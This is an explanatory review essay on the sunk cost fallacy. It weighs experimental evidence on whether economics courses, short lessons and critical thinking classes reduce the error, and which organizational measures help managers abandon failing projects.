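# Can people be trained to ignore sunk costs? Evidence from economics teaching, organizations and the rationalist community

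## What is a sunk cost error, and what would count as curing it?

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that cannot be recovered, such as the price of a nonrefundable ticket or the years someone has put into a career. A person who treats such a cost as in itself a reason to continue commits the sunk cost error, better known as the sunk cost fallacy. Philosophers often speak more neutrally of "honoring" sunk costs. Economics textbooks warn against the error, and psychologists have run experiments for more than forty years on how often people make it and why.

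### The correct comparison

A person deciding whether to finish a project should consider only future costs and benefits, and ignore what has already been spent. They should continue if V − C is greater than A, where V is the value of the finished result, C is the remaining cost, and A is the net value of the best other use of the same resources, including anything the unfinished work would sell for. Economists call A the opportunity cost of continuing.

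Suppose a company has spent $9 million on a project that needs $1 million more. If the finished product will be worth $0.6 million, finishing would lose another $0.4 million, so the company should stop. If the product will be worth $1.5 million, finishing would gain $0.5 million, so the company should finish unless it could net more than that by using the $1 million elsewhere. The project loses millions overall in both cases, but in the second, finishing cuts the total loss from $9 million to $8.5 million.

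So ignoring sunk costs does not always mean quitting. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gives Thomas Edison's decision to expand lamp production as an example of good reasoning. In the 1880s, his factory was running below capacity. Because it was already paid for, making 25 percent more lamps would add only 2 percent to his costs. Although his associates thought it was a very poor idea, Edison made the extra lamps and sold them in Europe for less than his average cost per lamp.

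### Catching people in the error

Researchers cannot observe why someone carried on with a project, so they compare people who face the same prospects after sinking different amounts. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) define the sunk cost effect formally in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*. Let P(r) be the probability that a person picks an option after sinking resources r into it, where r does not change what any option is worth. The person shows the effect if P(r) is greater than P(0). They use "fallacy" only for people who also wrongly believe that the option they picked is the better one.

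The best-known field test took place at the Ohio University theater. The first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket for 1982–83 were randomly assigned to pay the normal $15, $13 or $8. Arkes and Blumer dropped six people who had come as couples, which left 54, and counted color-coded ticket stubs after each play. Everyone held the same tickets, so the price they had paid should not have affected attendance. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

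That result is suggestive but weaker than it first looks. The early difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only because the tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only a difference in the predicted direction. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, which is odd if the size of the sunk cost drives behavior.

Questionnaires gave far larger differences. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the funds. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed starting the plane for $1 million despite the rival's better one, 10 of 60 agreed.

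The experiment by Ronayne and colleagues is useful because it involved real, if small, stakes, and people waste hypothetical money easily. Online workers counted letters in blocks of Latin text to earn a lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of $10. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered a free swap for a ticket with a 20 percent chance of $10. Of the 268 people who had earned the worse ticket, 62 (23 percent) kept it. Among 197 people who had received the worse ticket as a gift, 7 percent kept it, so mere ownership accounts for about a third of the effect. None of the 25 people who chose between the two tickets without already having one took the worse one. More recently, Bogdanov et al. (2026) found that people facing a demanding next step were more likely to continue if they had already put in more effort.

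### A first look at whether economics courses help

Arkes and Blumer also ran an early test of instruction, using a question about two ski trips. You have bought a $100 ticket for a weekend in Michigan and later a $50 ticket for one in Wisconsin, which you expect to enjoy more. The trips turn out to fall on the same weekend, and you can't return or sell either ticket. Choosing Michigan counts as the error.

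Of the psychology students, 22 of the 61 who had never taken college economics chose Michigan, as did 19 of the 59 who had taken at least one course. A third group was taking an economics course and had covered sunk costs that semester in both the textbook and lectures. Their professor handed out the question in class, and 20 of 61 still chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer concluded that general instruction in economics does not lessen the effect.

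The result is discouraging, but it rests on one question put to groups of about 60, and groups that small could easily miss an improvement of ten percentage points. The students had also chosen whether to take economics. The question itself may be a poor one. In another version, the respondent wins a free trip in a radio contest, again prefers Wisconsin, and learns that the Michigan trip is worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. Nobody has spent anything in this version, yet 44 of 86 chose Michigan, almost the same share as the 33 of 61 who chose it when Arkes and Blumer first asked the paid version. Some people probably take a higher price as a sign of a better trip, whatever the question tells them about their own preferences, and a course on sunk costs would not change that.

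*On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (Białek and Biesiada, 2025) reports two experiments in which 395 people answered sets of classic and newly written questions. Answers to the ski question were almost unrelated to answers to the other classic questions. The internal consistency of the sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.57, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want, so someone who gets one such question right may well get the next one wrong.

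### Why people do it

Arkes and Blumer's explanation is that people do not want to appear wasteful, and stopping would mean admitting that the earlier money bought nothing. They asked people to imagine heating two identical TV dinners, one bought on sale for $3 and the other for $5, and then having a guest cancel, so that they could eat only one. Most of the 89 people had no preference, as they should, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one.

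*Revisiting the psychology of waste* (Zhu and Feldman, 2025) repeated three later studies by Arkes, using 659 participants. One concerned a failing tent project whose owner could sell the unfinished cloth for $10,000. When the buyer was a roofer who would use the cloth, 60 percent of participants would still finish the tent, compared with 70 percent when the cloth would be sold for scrap at the same price. Two of the three studies replicated, with smaller effects than the originals. Avoiding waste therefore seems to be a real motive, but it accounts for ten percentage points in the tent study, and most people wanted to finish the tent even when the cloth would be used.

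The main rival explanation is self-justification, in which people carry on to avoid admitting that they chose badly. The organizational researcher Barry Staw reported in 1976 that business students who felt responsible for a losing investment put more into it than students whose earlier choice had done well. His work began the study of escalation of commitment, a wider phenomenon of which sunk costs are only one cause. The two explanations make different predictions about someone who inherits a failing project, since that person has no past choice to defend but can still hate waste. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar-proof plane as another company's project, 37 of 58 students would finish it, compared with 41 of 48 who imagined themselves as president of the company building it. Responsibility appears to make people more likely to continue, although most students would continue without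 it.

Sunk costs may also distort the forecast. Students told of the earlier spending put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent for those told of none. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the decision or followed from it. Either way, this is a problem for teaching, because a person can apply the forward-looking comparison correctly to an inflated value of V and still finish the wrong project.

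### A scale for measuring susceptibility

To test whether training works, researchers need a measure they can use before and after it. Ronayne and colleagues developed one, the SCE-8, by giving 528 people 18 imaginary scenarios and keeping the eight whose answers were most consistent with one another. In one scenario, you have put a lot of time into a failing project and could start something else that is more likely to succeed. Respondents mark a six-point scale from "Keep going with the project" to "Start something different". Each answer scores from 0 to 5, with 5 for the strongest preference for the option with the sunk cost, so totals run from 0 to 40. The average total was 9.5.

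The SCE-8's internal consistency was 0.75, much better than that of the older questions. Białek and Biesiada did not include the scale in their tests. Scores on it correlated at 0.26 with the choice to keep the worse lottery ticket, which corresponds to about 7 percent of the variation in what people did. A fall in someone's SCE-8 score is therefore only weak evidence that they will choose differently when something is at stake.

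### When past spending properly counts

The past matters whenever it changes V, C or A. Most obviously, it provides information. If a team has missed every deadline while spending $9 million, its estimate of $1 million to finish is probably too low. Information can also favor continuing. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a large past investment suggests somebody thought the goal valuable, perhaps with better evidence than you have now. Past effort can also raise the value of continuing. Ronayne and colleagues give the example of the violin, which is more rewarding to play after years of practice. Promises and reputation matter too, since a builder who abandons a half-finished house breaks a promise to the client and may lose the next contract.

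*The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (Doody, 2019) goes further. Suppose you paid $100 for an opera ticket, but on the night you would rather stay home. If you had found the ticket in the street, you would happily stay home. But staying home after paying reveals that you misjudged how you would feel or that your tastes have changed. Doody calls this "diachronic misfortune", meaning that your series of choices has led to an outcome worse, by your own lights, than one you could have had. Going to the opera hides the misfortune, because nobody can see that you don't feel like going. By contrast, a camper who rents an expensive raincoat for a weekend that turns out sunny feels no urge to wear it, because everyone can see the weather and the coat would hide nothing.

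Doody says people care about concealing such things because they depend on cooperation and look for partners who are predictable and usually succeed. Over time, people have come to want a flattering and plausible story about themselves for its own sake. He argues that acting on this desire is not unreasonable, and that honoring a sunk cost sometimes satisfies it.

Doody considers the objection, raised in other forms by earlier philosophers, that someone who goes to the opera to save face is acting on a present desire and not because of the $100 spent on tickets. In the same way, if unused tickets exploded, you would have an excellent reason to go, but that reason would be survival. He replies that the spending is much more closely tied to the reason for going in the face-saving case, because it is what makes staying home embarrassing. He also argues that hardly anyone honors sunk costs if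 that means acting on the bare fact of having spent, and that honoring them is often reasonable if it includes ordinary cases like the opera. He concedes that it is irrational for someone whose main aim is to make money.

The objection seems to merit more weight than he gives it. Story (2022), in *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, points out that people who appear to honor a sunk cost may be responding to a present consideration, such as guilt or a family quarrel. Such considerations belong in the forward-looking comparison, where their size matters. An executive who spends $1 million to obtain $0.6 million is paying $0.4 million for a better story, usually with other people's money. The lottery experiment also casts doubt on the claim that hardly anyone acts on the bare fact of having spent. Nearly a quarter of the anonymous workers kept a ticket that was plainly half as good, and it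 is hard to see what flattering story they were protecting.

### What would count as a cure

Psychologists use the term "debiasing" for any attempt to reduce a systematic error in judgment. One approach is to train the person, for instance by teaching the forward-looking comparison and having them practice it. Another is to change the situation, for instance by handing the decision to someone who did not start the project. The choice between them depends partly on what causes the error. A new decision-maker may help more than a lecture if executives stick with a project to defend their own past choices, but may not help if the cause is a dislike of waste, which the newcomer may share.

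Success can also mean very different things, and four standards, each harder to meet than the one before, help to keep claims about training apart:

1. The person knows the rule and can state it.
2. The person applies it on a test, such as the ski question or the SCE-8.
3. The person applies it in settings unlike those of the lesson, which psychologists call transfer. Someone who learned it from examples about money might use it on a failing friendship or a dull book.
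4. The person decides better in life, so that their projects, jobs and purchases turn out better on the whole than they would have without the training.

All of Arkes and Blumer's economics students had the chance to learn the rule that sunk costs should be ignored, but a third of them still failed a one-question test of it. Passing the test would have been only weak evidence that a student followed the rule in everyday life.

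Sunk costs can also make people quit too early. Doody describes research by Chip Heath on people who abandon a project because its total cost exceeds its value, even when finishing would lose them less. In the $9 million example, a manager making this mistake would refuse to spend the last $1 million on a product worth $1.5 million because it can never earn back the full $10 million. The SCE-8 cannot detect it, because sticking with the earlier investment is the wrong answer to all eight questions, and a person who gave up on everything would get a perfect score of zero. A fair test of training has to include some projects that people should finish.

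## Do economists make fewer sunk cost errors, and can a course teach others to avoid them?

Arkes and Blumer's economics students did little better than anyone else, but they were still students. Professional economists have worked with the idea of sunk costs for years, so if training can prevent the error, they are a sensible group to look at first.

Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, studied people with long formal training. They also studied beginners, some of whom they randomly assigned to a short lesson. They focused on three "cost-benefit rules" from microeconomics: choose the option with the greatest net benefit, ignore sunk costs, and count opportunity costs. They concluded that training changed how both groups reasoned and what they reported doing.

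### Economists and other professors

The researchers asked economists, biologists and humanities professors at the University of Michigan about policy questions and everyday choices. Nisbett's *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* describes one question about the university's decision to tear down its old hospital and build a new one instead of renovating. The old hospital had been extremely expensive to build, but that should not have affected anyone's answer.

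The writer Gwern quotes the main results in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*. Economists followed the rules more closely than the other professors on questions about net benefit and opportunity cost. They also did better on the sunk cost questions, but that difference was not significant at the usual 5 percent level (p < 0.15). Nisbett later wrote that economists are "much more likely" to apply cost-benefit principles correctly to all kinds of problems. That may be fair for the three rules taken together, but the sunk cost result does not support so strong a claim.

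The researchers also asked the professors what they had done in their own lives. Economists were more likely to report having dropped a research project because it was not proving worthwhile. To check whether economists simply drop more projects for any reason, the researchers also asked about projects dropped for lack of funding, and professors in the three disciplines gave the same answer on average. Other explanations remain possible. An economist with a dataset can probably drop a project more easily than a biologist with a laboratory to run. People who already think in costs and benefits may also be more likely to choose economics. Finally, the answers are self-reports from people who know that their profession admires quitting at the right moment, and the researchers did not observe any economist's actual decision to quit.

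Knowing the expected answer is a bigger advantage than it sounds, because many people don't know it. *Task 3*, an answer sheet from a university class on the 1990 paper, reports that untrained participants were more likely to prefer the correct answer themselves than to pick it as the economist's answer, apparently because they assumed an economist would hate waste.

Research on intelligence gives another reason to worry about this. Stanovich and West gave each student one version of a problem, either with a sunk cost or without. The sunk cost swayed students with high and low scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, about equally. But when the same researchers had people answer both versions of a similar problem, ability made a difference. Able people who see both versions probably notice what the question is testing, and economists might well notice it after seeing only one.

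People who ignore sunk costs in their own field may not do so elsewhere. In a 1999 experiment by Bornstein and colleagues, which the same essay describes, medical residents ignored past investment when judging whether to switch a patient's treatment, but their reasoning about non-medical situations resembled that of undergraduates. Fennema and Perkins (2008) found that accountants, business students and accounting undergraduates all did better on sunk cost decisions than psychology undergraduates. Performance rose with the number of managerial accounting courses a person had taken, but not with years of financial work.

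### Do people who follow the rules fare better?

Economists give two arguments for reasoning as they do. They can prove that cost-benefit rules maximize outcomes under their own assumptions, and they point out that corporations pay decision experts for advice. Nisbett finds neither argument very persuasive, and notes that corporations also pay handwriting analysts. In *Who Uses the Cost-Benefit Rules of Choice?*, Larrick, Nisbett and Morgan (1993) instead examined whether people who use the rules get more of what people generally want.

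They found that professors who regularly used the rules had higher salaries and bigger raises, and that students who used them more often had better grades. Intelligence could explain the link with grades, but students whose grades were higher than their SAT scores predicted were also more likely to use the rules. Nisbett concludes that choosing wisely helps people achieve more.

But factors other than I.Q. could also produce this pattern. Diligent students get better grades than their test scores predict, and they may also pick up the approved answers in class. Well-paid professors can more easily afford to leave an expensive meal uneaten. The findings also cover all three rules together, so they can't show that ignoring sunk costs in particular helped anyone.

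Evidence on sunk costs alone is less encouraging. Carpenter, Matthews and Brown (2005), in *The Determinants of Sunk Cost Sensitivity*, gave 106 undergraduates imaginary scenarios and found that their tendency to commit the error was more or less unrelated to their grades and SAT scores. Students from richer families were less prone to it, perhaps because money makes sunk costs easier to ignore. Gwern also cites Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2007), who asked people about 34 bad outcomes, such as missing a flight, bouncing a check or going bankrupt. After they controlled for decision-making styles, the correlation between resisting sunk costs and avoiding these outcomes was only 0.13. If ignoring sunk costs improves people's lives, the benefit is too small or too scattered to show up clearly in these measures.

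### Teaching the rule in under an hour

Nisbett reports that Michigan undergraduates who had taken one economics course were no more likely to use the cost-benefit rules than those who had taken none. This agrees with what Arkes and Blumer found in Ohio and Oregon. Nisbett blames the way colleges teach the subject. In *Tools for Smarter Thinking* (2016), an article for the educators' association ASCD, he complains that his university's microeconomics textbook mentions sunk costs once and gives a single example.

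The short lesson in the 1990 research taught the sunk cost and opportunity cost rules much more directly, in less than an hour, using either financial or non-financial examples. Trained students gave better answers to hypothetical problems. Because the researchers chose at random who received the lesson, the students' prior interest in economics cannot explain this result. Whichever type of example they had studied, trained students did equally well on financial and non-financial problems.

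Nisbett describes a further test two weeks after training. Callers posing as opinion pollsters asked the students questions that did not look like the ones in the lesson, and the trained students again followed the rules more than untrained ones did. This is among the best designs in the literature, because students who think they are answering a poll have less reason to show off what they learned. It shows that the training still carried over to new kinds of questions after two weeks, though only in what people said.

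The evidence on behavior is thinner. The researchers asked students how many objects and activities they had paid for but not used in the past month. A higher count was meant to show better reasoning, since a person who ignores sunk costs will stop using a bad purchase. Trained students reported 1.14 on average and untrained students 0.84, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The measure is also hard to interpret, because someone who has just learned that abandoning a purchase can be smart may simply be more willing to admit doing it.

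The comparison involved only about 80 people, so it could easily have missed a modest real effect. Gwern therefore goes too far in reading these results as showing that training carries over little to people's lives. The unqualified claim in the 1990 paper's abstract that training affected reported behavior is also too strong for sunk costs.

### Ten minutes in a microeconomics class

A recent attempt used much less time. In *Does Learning Economics Make You Less Susceptible to the Sunk Cost Fallacy?*, Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer (2025) gave the SCE-8 to students in an introductory microeconomics course at the University of Texas at Austin. They took it on the first day of class and again about halfway through the semester, right after a 10- to 12-minute lesson.

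The lesson opened with "Let It Go" from the film *Frozen*, whose heroine would commit the sunk cost error if she let her past affect her future decisions. The instructor then defined sunk costs and asked for a show of hands on whether students would walk out of a bad movie. Finally, as the song "Closing Time" played, small groups worked on when a bar should close for the night. Most students got the first two questions about the bar right, but only 28 percent correctly said it should stay open when the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost. The instructor went over the answers before the second survey.

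Among the 256 students, the average SCE-8 score fell from 10.35 to 8.79 out of 40, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The fall was statistically significant, but the study had no untaught comparison group. By the second test, the students had also taken half a semester of economics and seen the same eight questions before, and either could account for some of the change. The researchers gave the scale a third time at the end of the semester but discarded the results because only 113 students took part, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasted.

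Students who had taken economics before improved from 10.08 to 8.22. Those new to the subject went from 10.80 to 9.76, which was not a significant change. The two falls differ by only 0.8 points, about as much as chance alone would typically produce in groups of this size, so the beginners may have learned just as much. Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer say that experienced students mostly drove the overall result, but this doesn't show that the lesson works only as a refresher.

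Economics majors started at 10.55, no better than students outside business and economics, and finished at 7.60, the lowest of any group, though there were only 41 of them. Their starting score is evidence against one form of the selection explanation, that people who choose economics already ignore sunk costs. It is weaker evidence about people who go on to become professors.

The gains were also uneven. Scores improved on questions about a half-written wedding toast and a failing relationship, but not on those about a Halloween costume or a planned route. Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer group the last two with other questions about wasted time, and guess that students don't value their time very highly. A simpler explanation is that a ten-minute lesson about money and closing hours doesn't help people recognize a sunk cost in something as different as a Halloween costume.

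### A semester of practice

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, set out to train people to recognize when the sunk cost rule applies. They start from the observation that most people already accept the rule in some cases but fail to see that other cases are of the same kind. Their course, a critical thinking class in a university philosophy department, taught the rule along with four others, including one about opportunity costs and one about inferring causes from correlations.

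The lessons on each rule began with a commitment phase. The teacher presented an easy case, such as a young person who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort they have put into it. Most students saw the mistake for themselves, and the class worked out the rule and publicly agreed to it. They also learned a rhyme to remember it by. Among thousands of students over the years, none had publicly refused to commit to a rule.

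The recognition phase took up the rest of the semester. Students faced harder cases, in which many of them were inclined to break the rule they had endorsed. When someone did, the teacher reminded them of the easy case and asked whether this one was any different. The students then had to resolve the inconsistency themselves, often with some embarrassment. Sunk cost problems were interleaved with problems about the other rules, so students had to work out what kind of problem each one was, as they would outside the classroom. They would not have had to do this if they had been given ten sunk cost problems in a row.

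The researchers compared 113 students in two of these classes with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes at the same university. All answered one sunk cost question at the start and end of the semester. In it, Sam has paid a nonrefundable $500 deposit on a beach house, and now realizes that he would enjoy a mountain resort far more. Students rated how much reason these facts give to accept that the deposit "weighs in favor of going to the beach", from 1 (no reason, the correct answer) to 7 (very strong reason).

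The trained group's average fell from 5.37 to 1.41, while the comparison group's barely changed, from 5.53 to 5.55. Bishop and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 2.01, a difference of about two standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large in psychology. They estimate that successful attempts at debiasing usually achieve about 0.5, and that researchers rarely follow up for more than a few weeks.

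Sixteen months later, the researchers emailed everyone a new set of questions. The sunk cost question was now about whether a country should treat its losses in a four-year war as a reason to keep fighting. Trained students averaged 1.86 and the others 4.17. But only 94 of the original 397 replied, and only 28 of those had taken the class. The trained students who replied had also scored 0.8 points better than the other repliers before the course began, so perhaps a third of the later gap already existed then. The rest of the gap is still large for a class that ended more than a year earlier.

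Bishop and colleagues included two skepticism checks to test whether the course had simply taught students to doubt everything. In these items, the facts do support the conclusion. One described a country where crime fell by 3 percent after a new law, compared with 1 percent in similar countries without such a law. If the trained students had learned to doubt everything, their ratings of these items should have dropped as well, but the ratings barely changed by the end of the semester. At 16 months, the trained students were somewhat more doubtful than the others on one of the two items.

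This is some evidence against general cynicism, but neither check involved a sunk cost. The test has the same gap as the SCE-8. A student who marked 1 whenever an item mentioned past spending would get a perfect score, so we can't tell from the scores whether these students understood the rule or just learned to reject persistence automatically.

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Students chose their own classes, although the two groups were so similar at the start that this is unlikely to explain much. Each test used a single sunk cost item, and the format stayed the same even when the topic changed from a beach house to a war. One of the researchers taught the trained classes, so the 16-month survey came from someone those students knew and may have reminded them which answer was expected. The question also makes that answer easy to guess, because it names the sunk cost and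 asks whether it counts. Ratings may not match behavior either, since a person could rate the deposit as no reason to go to the beach house and still go.

### What practice and feedback seem to add

Shorter interventions have produced smaller effects. Sirois (2019) devised a classroom exercise of about 40 minutes, based on famous scenarios from psychology, that helps students distinguish sunk costs from fixed costs they can still avoid. Bishop and colleagues put its effect at d = 0.36. They also cite three studies by Hafenbrack and colleagues (2014), in which people who had just done 15 minutes of mindfulness meditation committed the sunk cost error less than people who had let their minds wander (d = 0.75, 0.49 and 0.67).

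The meditators did better than Sirois's students without having learned any rule. We should therefore be cautious about tests given straight after an intervention, because they can measure a temporary state of mind as easily as learning. This is the main reason to take the critical thinking class more seriously than the other interventions, even after discounting its very large effect size (d) because the question was obvious. Meditation may well help someone who is about to make a decision, but these studies tested its immediate effect, and people may need to decide whether to abandon a project at any time.

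My best guess is that a short lesson is enough to teach the rule, and that practice with correction teaches people to notice when it applies. The Michigan experiment counts somewhat against this, since its students transferred the rule to new problems after less than an hour. The critical thinking class also differed from a lecture in having grades, rhymes, public promises and months of repetition, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these made the difference. A fairly cheap experiment could help by having two classes spend the same hours on the same examples, with only one class having to find the sunk costs unprompted and being told when it missed them.

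## Which changes help organizations abandon failing projects?

People who are trained to ignore sunk costs still have to catch the error while they are making it. Organizations can also change the situation in which people decide. This is worth trying because a manager who understands sunk costs can still have a stake in defending a project they chose.

*Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) describes the Long Island Lighting Company, which set out in 1965 to build a nuclear power plant for an estimated $70 million. It spent more than $6 billion, and the plant never operated commercially. The company had many chances to stop, and it matters who made the decision each time and what they stood to lose.

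### How much does responsibility matter?

Staw's 1976 experiment is the main reason organizations worry about who decides whether to continue a project. He asked 240 undergraduates to make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others read that another financial officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave an especially large share to the chosen division when they had picked it themselves and it had declined. Staw took this as evidence of self-justification.

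Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave the same scenario to 365 Polish speakers and found no effect of responsibility. Participants put more money into the more promising division. However, Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their first choice in writing, and the 2021 study left out this step. If writing a justification is what commits people to a choice, the omission could explain the different result. It could also make the finding less applicable to managers, who usually have to write a case for the projects they propose.

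*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) followed Staw's procedure more closely with 400 online participants and reported partial support. People who had chosen the failing division gave it $8.41 million on average, compared with $6.99 million from people who had inherited it. But the gap was wider when the division had done well, at $11.49 million against $9.02 million. Self-justification doesn't predict the wider gap, because people whose choice succeeded have no mistake to justify. Even the people responsible for a failing division gave it less than half of the new money on average.

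These decisions were all hypothetical. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran a version under the usual protocols of experimental economics. Participants reacted differently to bad news when they had been responsible for the investment and the news came with a financial loss. Responsibility therefore probably matters in some circumstances, but the effect is smaller and less dependable than one would expect from fifty years of citations.

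### Six techniques compared

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, went looking for remedies. Their participants made an investment, received bad news about it, and decided how much more to put in. Different groups received different instructions, and three of these reduced the later investment:

- setting minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if the project missed them
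- making a bad outcome less threatening to the person who had made the decision
- telling people that they would be judged on how they made the decision

*Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix) also describes the techniques that did not help. One group had to outline the advantages and disadvantages of each option in detail. Another learned that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability. A third learned that they would be evaluated on how well their initial investment turned out, and this increased their commitment. That makes sense if they saw rescuing the investment as their only way to get a good evaluation.

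Most companies already ask for careful analysis, so it is useful to know that the detailed outline failed. People who want to continue a project can presumably fill the "advantages" column easily.

### Making failure less threatening

A manager who expects to lose their reputation if a project fails has a strong reason to gamble on saving it. If the company reduces that threat, the manager should find it easier to look at the evidence. Some later work supports this. *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalating commitment* (2008) reports that people escalated less after they had a chance to affirm a value important to them.

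The results of an earlier test with working managers suggest the opposite. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, recruited 123 employees of an international engineering firm and wrote a scenario with the help of its management. In the scenario, the firm had authorized $100,000 to win a $1 million sale and had spent $60,000 of it, but the client now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Spending the last $40,000 would give the firm a 20 percent chance of recovering the whole $100,000. On average, that means paying $40,000 to get back $20,000, so the firm should stop.

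Some participants read that they had shown good judgment despite the setback, while others read that they had shown poor judgment and that people could view the result as a disaster. Among those who imagined having authorized the spending, 21 of 31 chose to continue after the reassurance, compared with 9 of 29 after the blame. The reassured managers also saw less risk in spending more. They may have taken praise for their original judgment as a sign that the project was still sound. Affirming a value unrelated to the project wouldn't give that impression, which could explain why the two studies had different results.

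Dunegan and colleagues suggest that companies keep the original manager and present disappointing results in a negative light. This seems risky as general advice, because everyone in their scenario had accurate figures, while in a real company the manager who fears blame often supplies the figures. Blame could make managers stop sooner once they admit that a project is failing, but it could also make them admit it much later.

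### Setting a stopping rule in advance

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a project will end or face review. A company launching a product might decide to withdraw it if sales are below 20,000 units after a year. The people who set the number have no losses to defend yet, and a specific number should be harder to explain away later than a general feeling that things are going badly.

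In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives, who showed a strong bias toward continuing with failing products. Asking the executives to commit to their own stopping rule at launch did little to reduce this bias. A predetermined rule worked much better, and handing the decision to someone new worked slightly better still, but none of the five aids removed the bias completely.

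The weak result for self-made rules conflicts with Simonson and Staw's finding that minimum targets helped, since participants set those targets themselves. Executives may choose lenient rules or find reasons to make an exception. People may also work harder for goals they have chosen. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* reports experiments in which people put more time into their original course of action when they had set the goal themselves than when they had inherited it. A company that wants a stopping rule to bind a project's manager should probably have someone else write it.

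The other aids gave the executives better information, for instance by drawing attention to possible bad outcomes or the opportunity cost of continuing. These did not help much, apparently because managers distorted the information to justify their commitment. This suggests that training may not help much either. Counting opportunity costs is one of the rules that economics courses teach, and a reminder at the moment of decision ought to be at least as effective as a lesson weeks earlier.

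Information can sometimes help, however. Pala and colleagues asked business students to imagine sitting on the board of a supermarket chain and supporting a discount strategy that then did badly. After the bad news, students given no further help invested an average of €624,000 in the strategy. Those given a diagram of how the factors affecting the business influence one another invested €433,000, and those given a plain list of the factors invested €489,000. The diagram group invested significantly less than the group without help, but the diagram and list groups did not differ significantly. The result may differ from Boulding's because students who spend a few minutes on an imaginary strategy have less to defend than senior executives do.

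A fixed rule also applies regardless of why a project missed its target. Two products that each sold 15,000 units would both fail the test, even if one sold poorly because few people wanted it and the other because of a three-month strike at the factory. A rule that triggers an independent review would handle this better than one that ends the project automatically, although a review gives supporters another chance to argue for the project.

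### Judging how managers decide

A company can judge managers on how they made their decisions (process accountability) rather than on how their projects turned out (outcome accountability). It would look at what evidence they sought and whether they considered alternatives. Managers can then earn credit for a well-reasoned decision to stop, so they no longer need the project to succeed. Expecting to explain their reasoning may also make them think more carefully.

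Process accountability is the most appealing of Simonson and Staw's techniques in theory, but it has the strongest evidence against it. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) wanted to study how process and outcome accountability combine. In their first experiment, they kept the materials and procedure as close as possible to Simonson and Staw's, and found no effect of either kind. They found no effect in a second experiment either, with more participants and a stronger manipulation than Simonson and Staw had used.

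Two careful failed replications should outweigh one earlier success. They don't show that process reviews are useless in companies, where a reviewer can ask awkward questions and influence promotions for years. But anyone who recommends such reviews as a proven remedy for escalation is relying on a result that other researchers could not reproduce. FORRT, an open-science project that keeps a public atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the 1992 paper.

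### Replacing the decision-maker

If responsibility causes escalation, letting someone else make the next decision should reduce it. Boulding's executives did best under this arrangement, but at the engineering firm a change of manager made little difference overall. There, 26 of the 58 participants who read that a predecessor had authorized the spending chose to continue, compared with 30 of the 60 who imagined having authorized it themselves.

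The benefit of replacing the manager depended on how the firm had judged the original decision. When it had praised the decision, 11 of 28 successors continued, compared with 21 of 31 original managers. When it had criticized the decision, 15 of 30 successors continued, compared with 9 of 29 original managers. The second difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that replacing a manager who has already been criticized helps.

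*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2008) offers an explanation for why a new manager only sometimes helps. People who chose a project nearly always like it, since that is why they chose it. People who inherit one are a mixture of supporters and skeptics. Suppose supporters would invest another $12 million and skeptics $8 million, regardless of who made the original choice. The people who chose the project would then invest $12 million on average. Those who inherited it would average $10 million if half of them were skeptics. The $2 million gap would look like self-justification even though nobody was defending a past decision.

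In two experiments, responsibility had no effect beyond this difference in preferences. People who had inherited a course of action but preferred it reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. The same account would explain why Dhanda and colleagues found a gap after success as well as failure, because people who like a division will favor it in both cases.

So replacing a project's manager with the deputy who helped plan it may change very little. The company should look for someone who would not have chosen the project. This goes against how companies usually fill such jobs, since they normally treat enthusiasm for the work as a qualification.

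A successor may also identify with the person they replace. In one of three experiments by Gunia and colleagues, 55 undergraduates took over from an earlier participant who had invested in a division that then did badly. Those who had imagined his thoughts and feelings invested more in that division than those who had tried to stay objective (d = 0.58). In another, 33 economics majors wrote about a time they had worked with others or alone. Those who wrote about working with others then invested more in a stranger's failing choice (d = 0.96).

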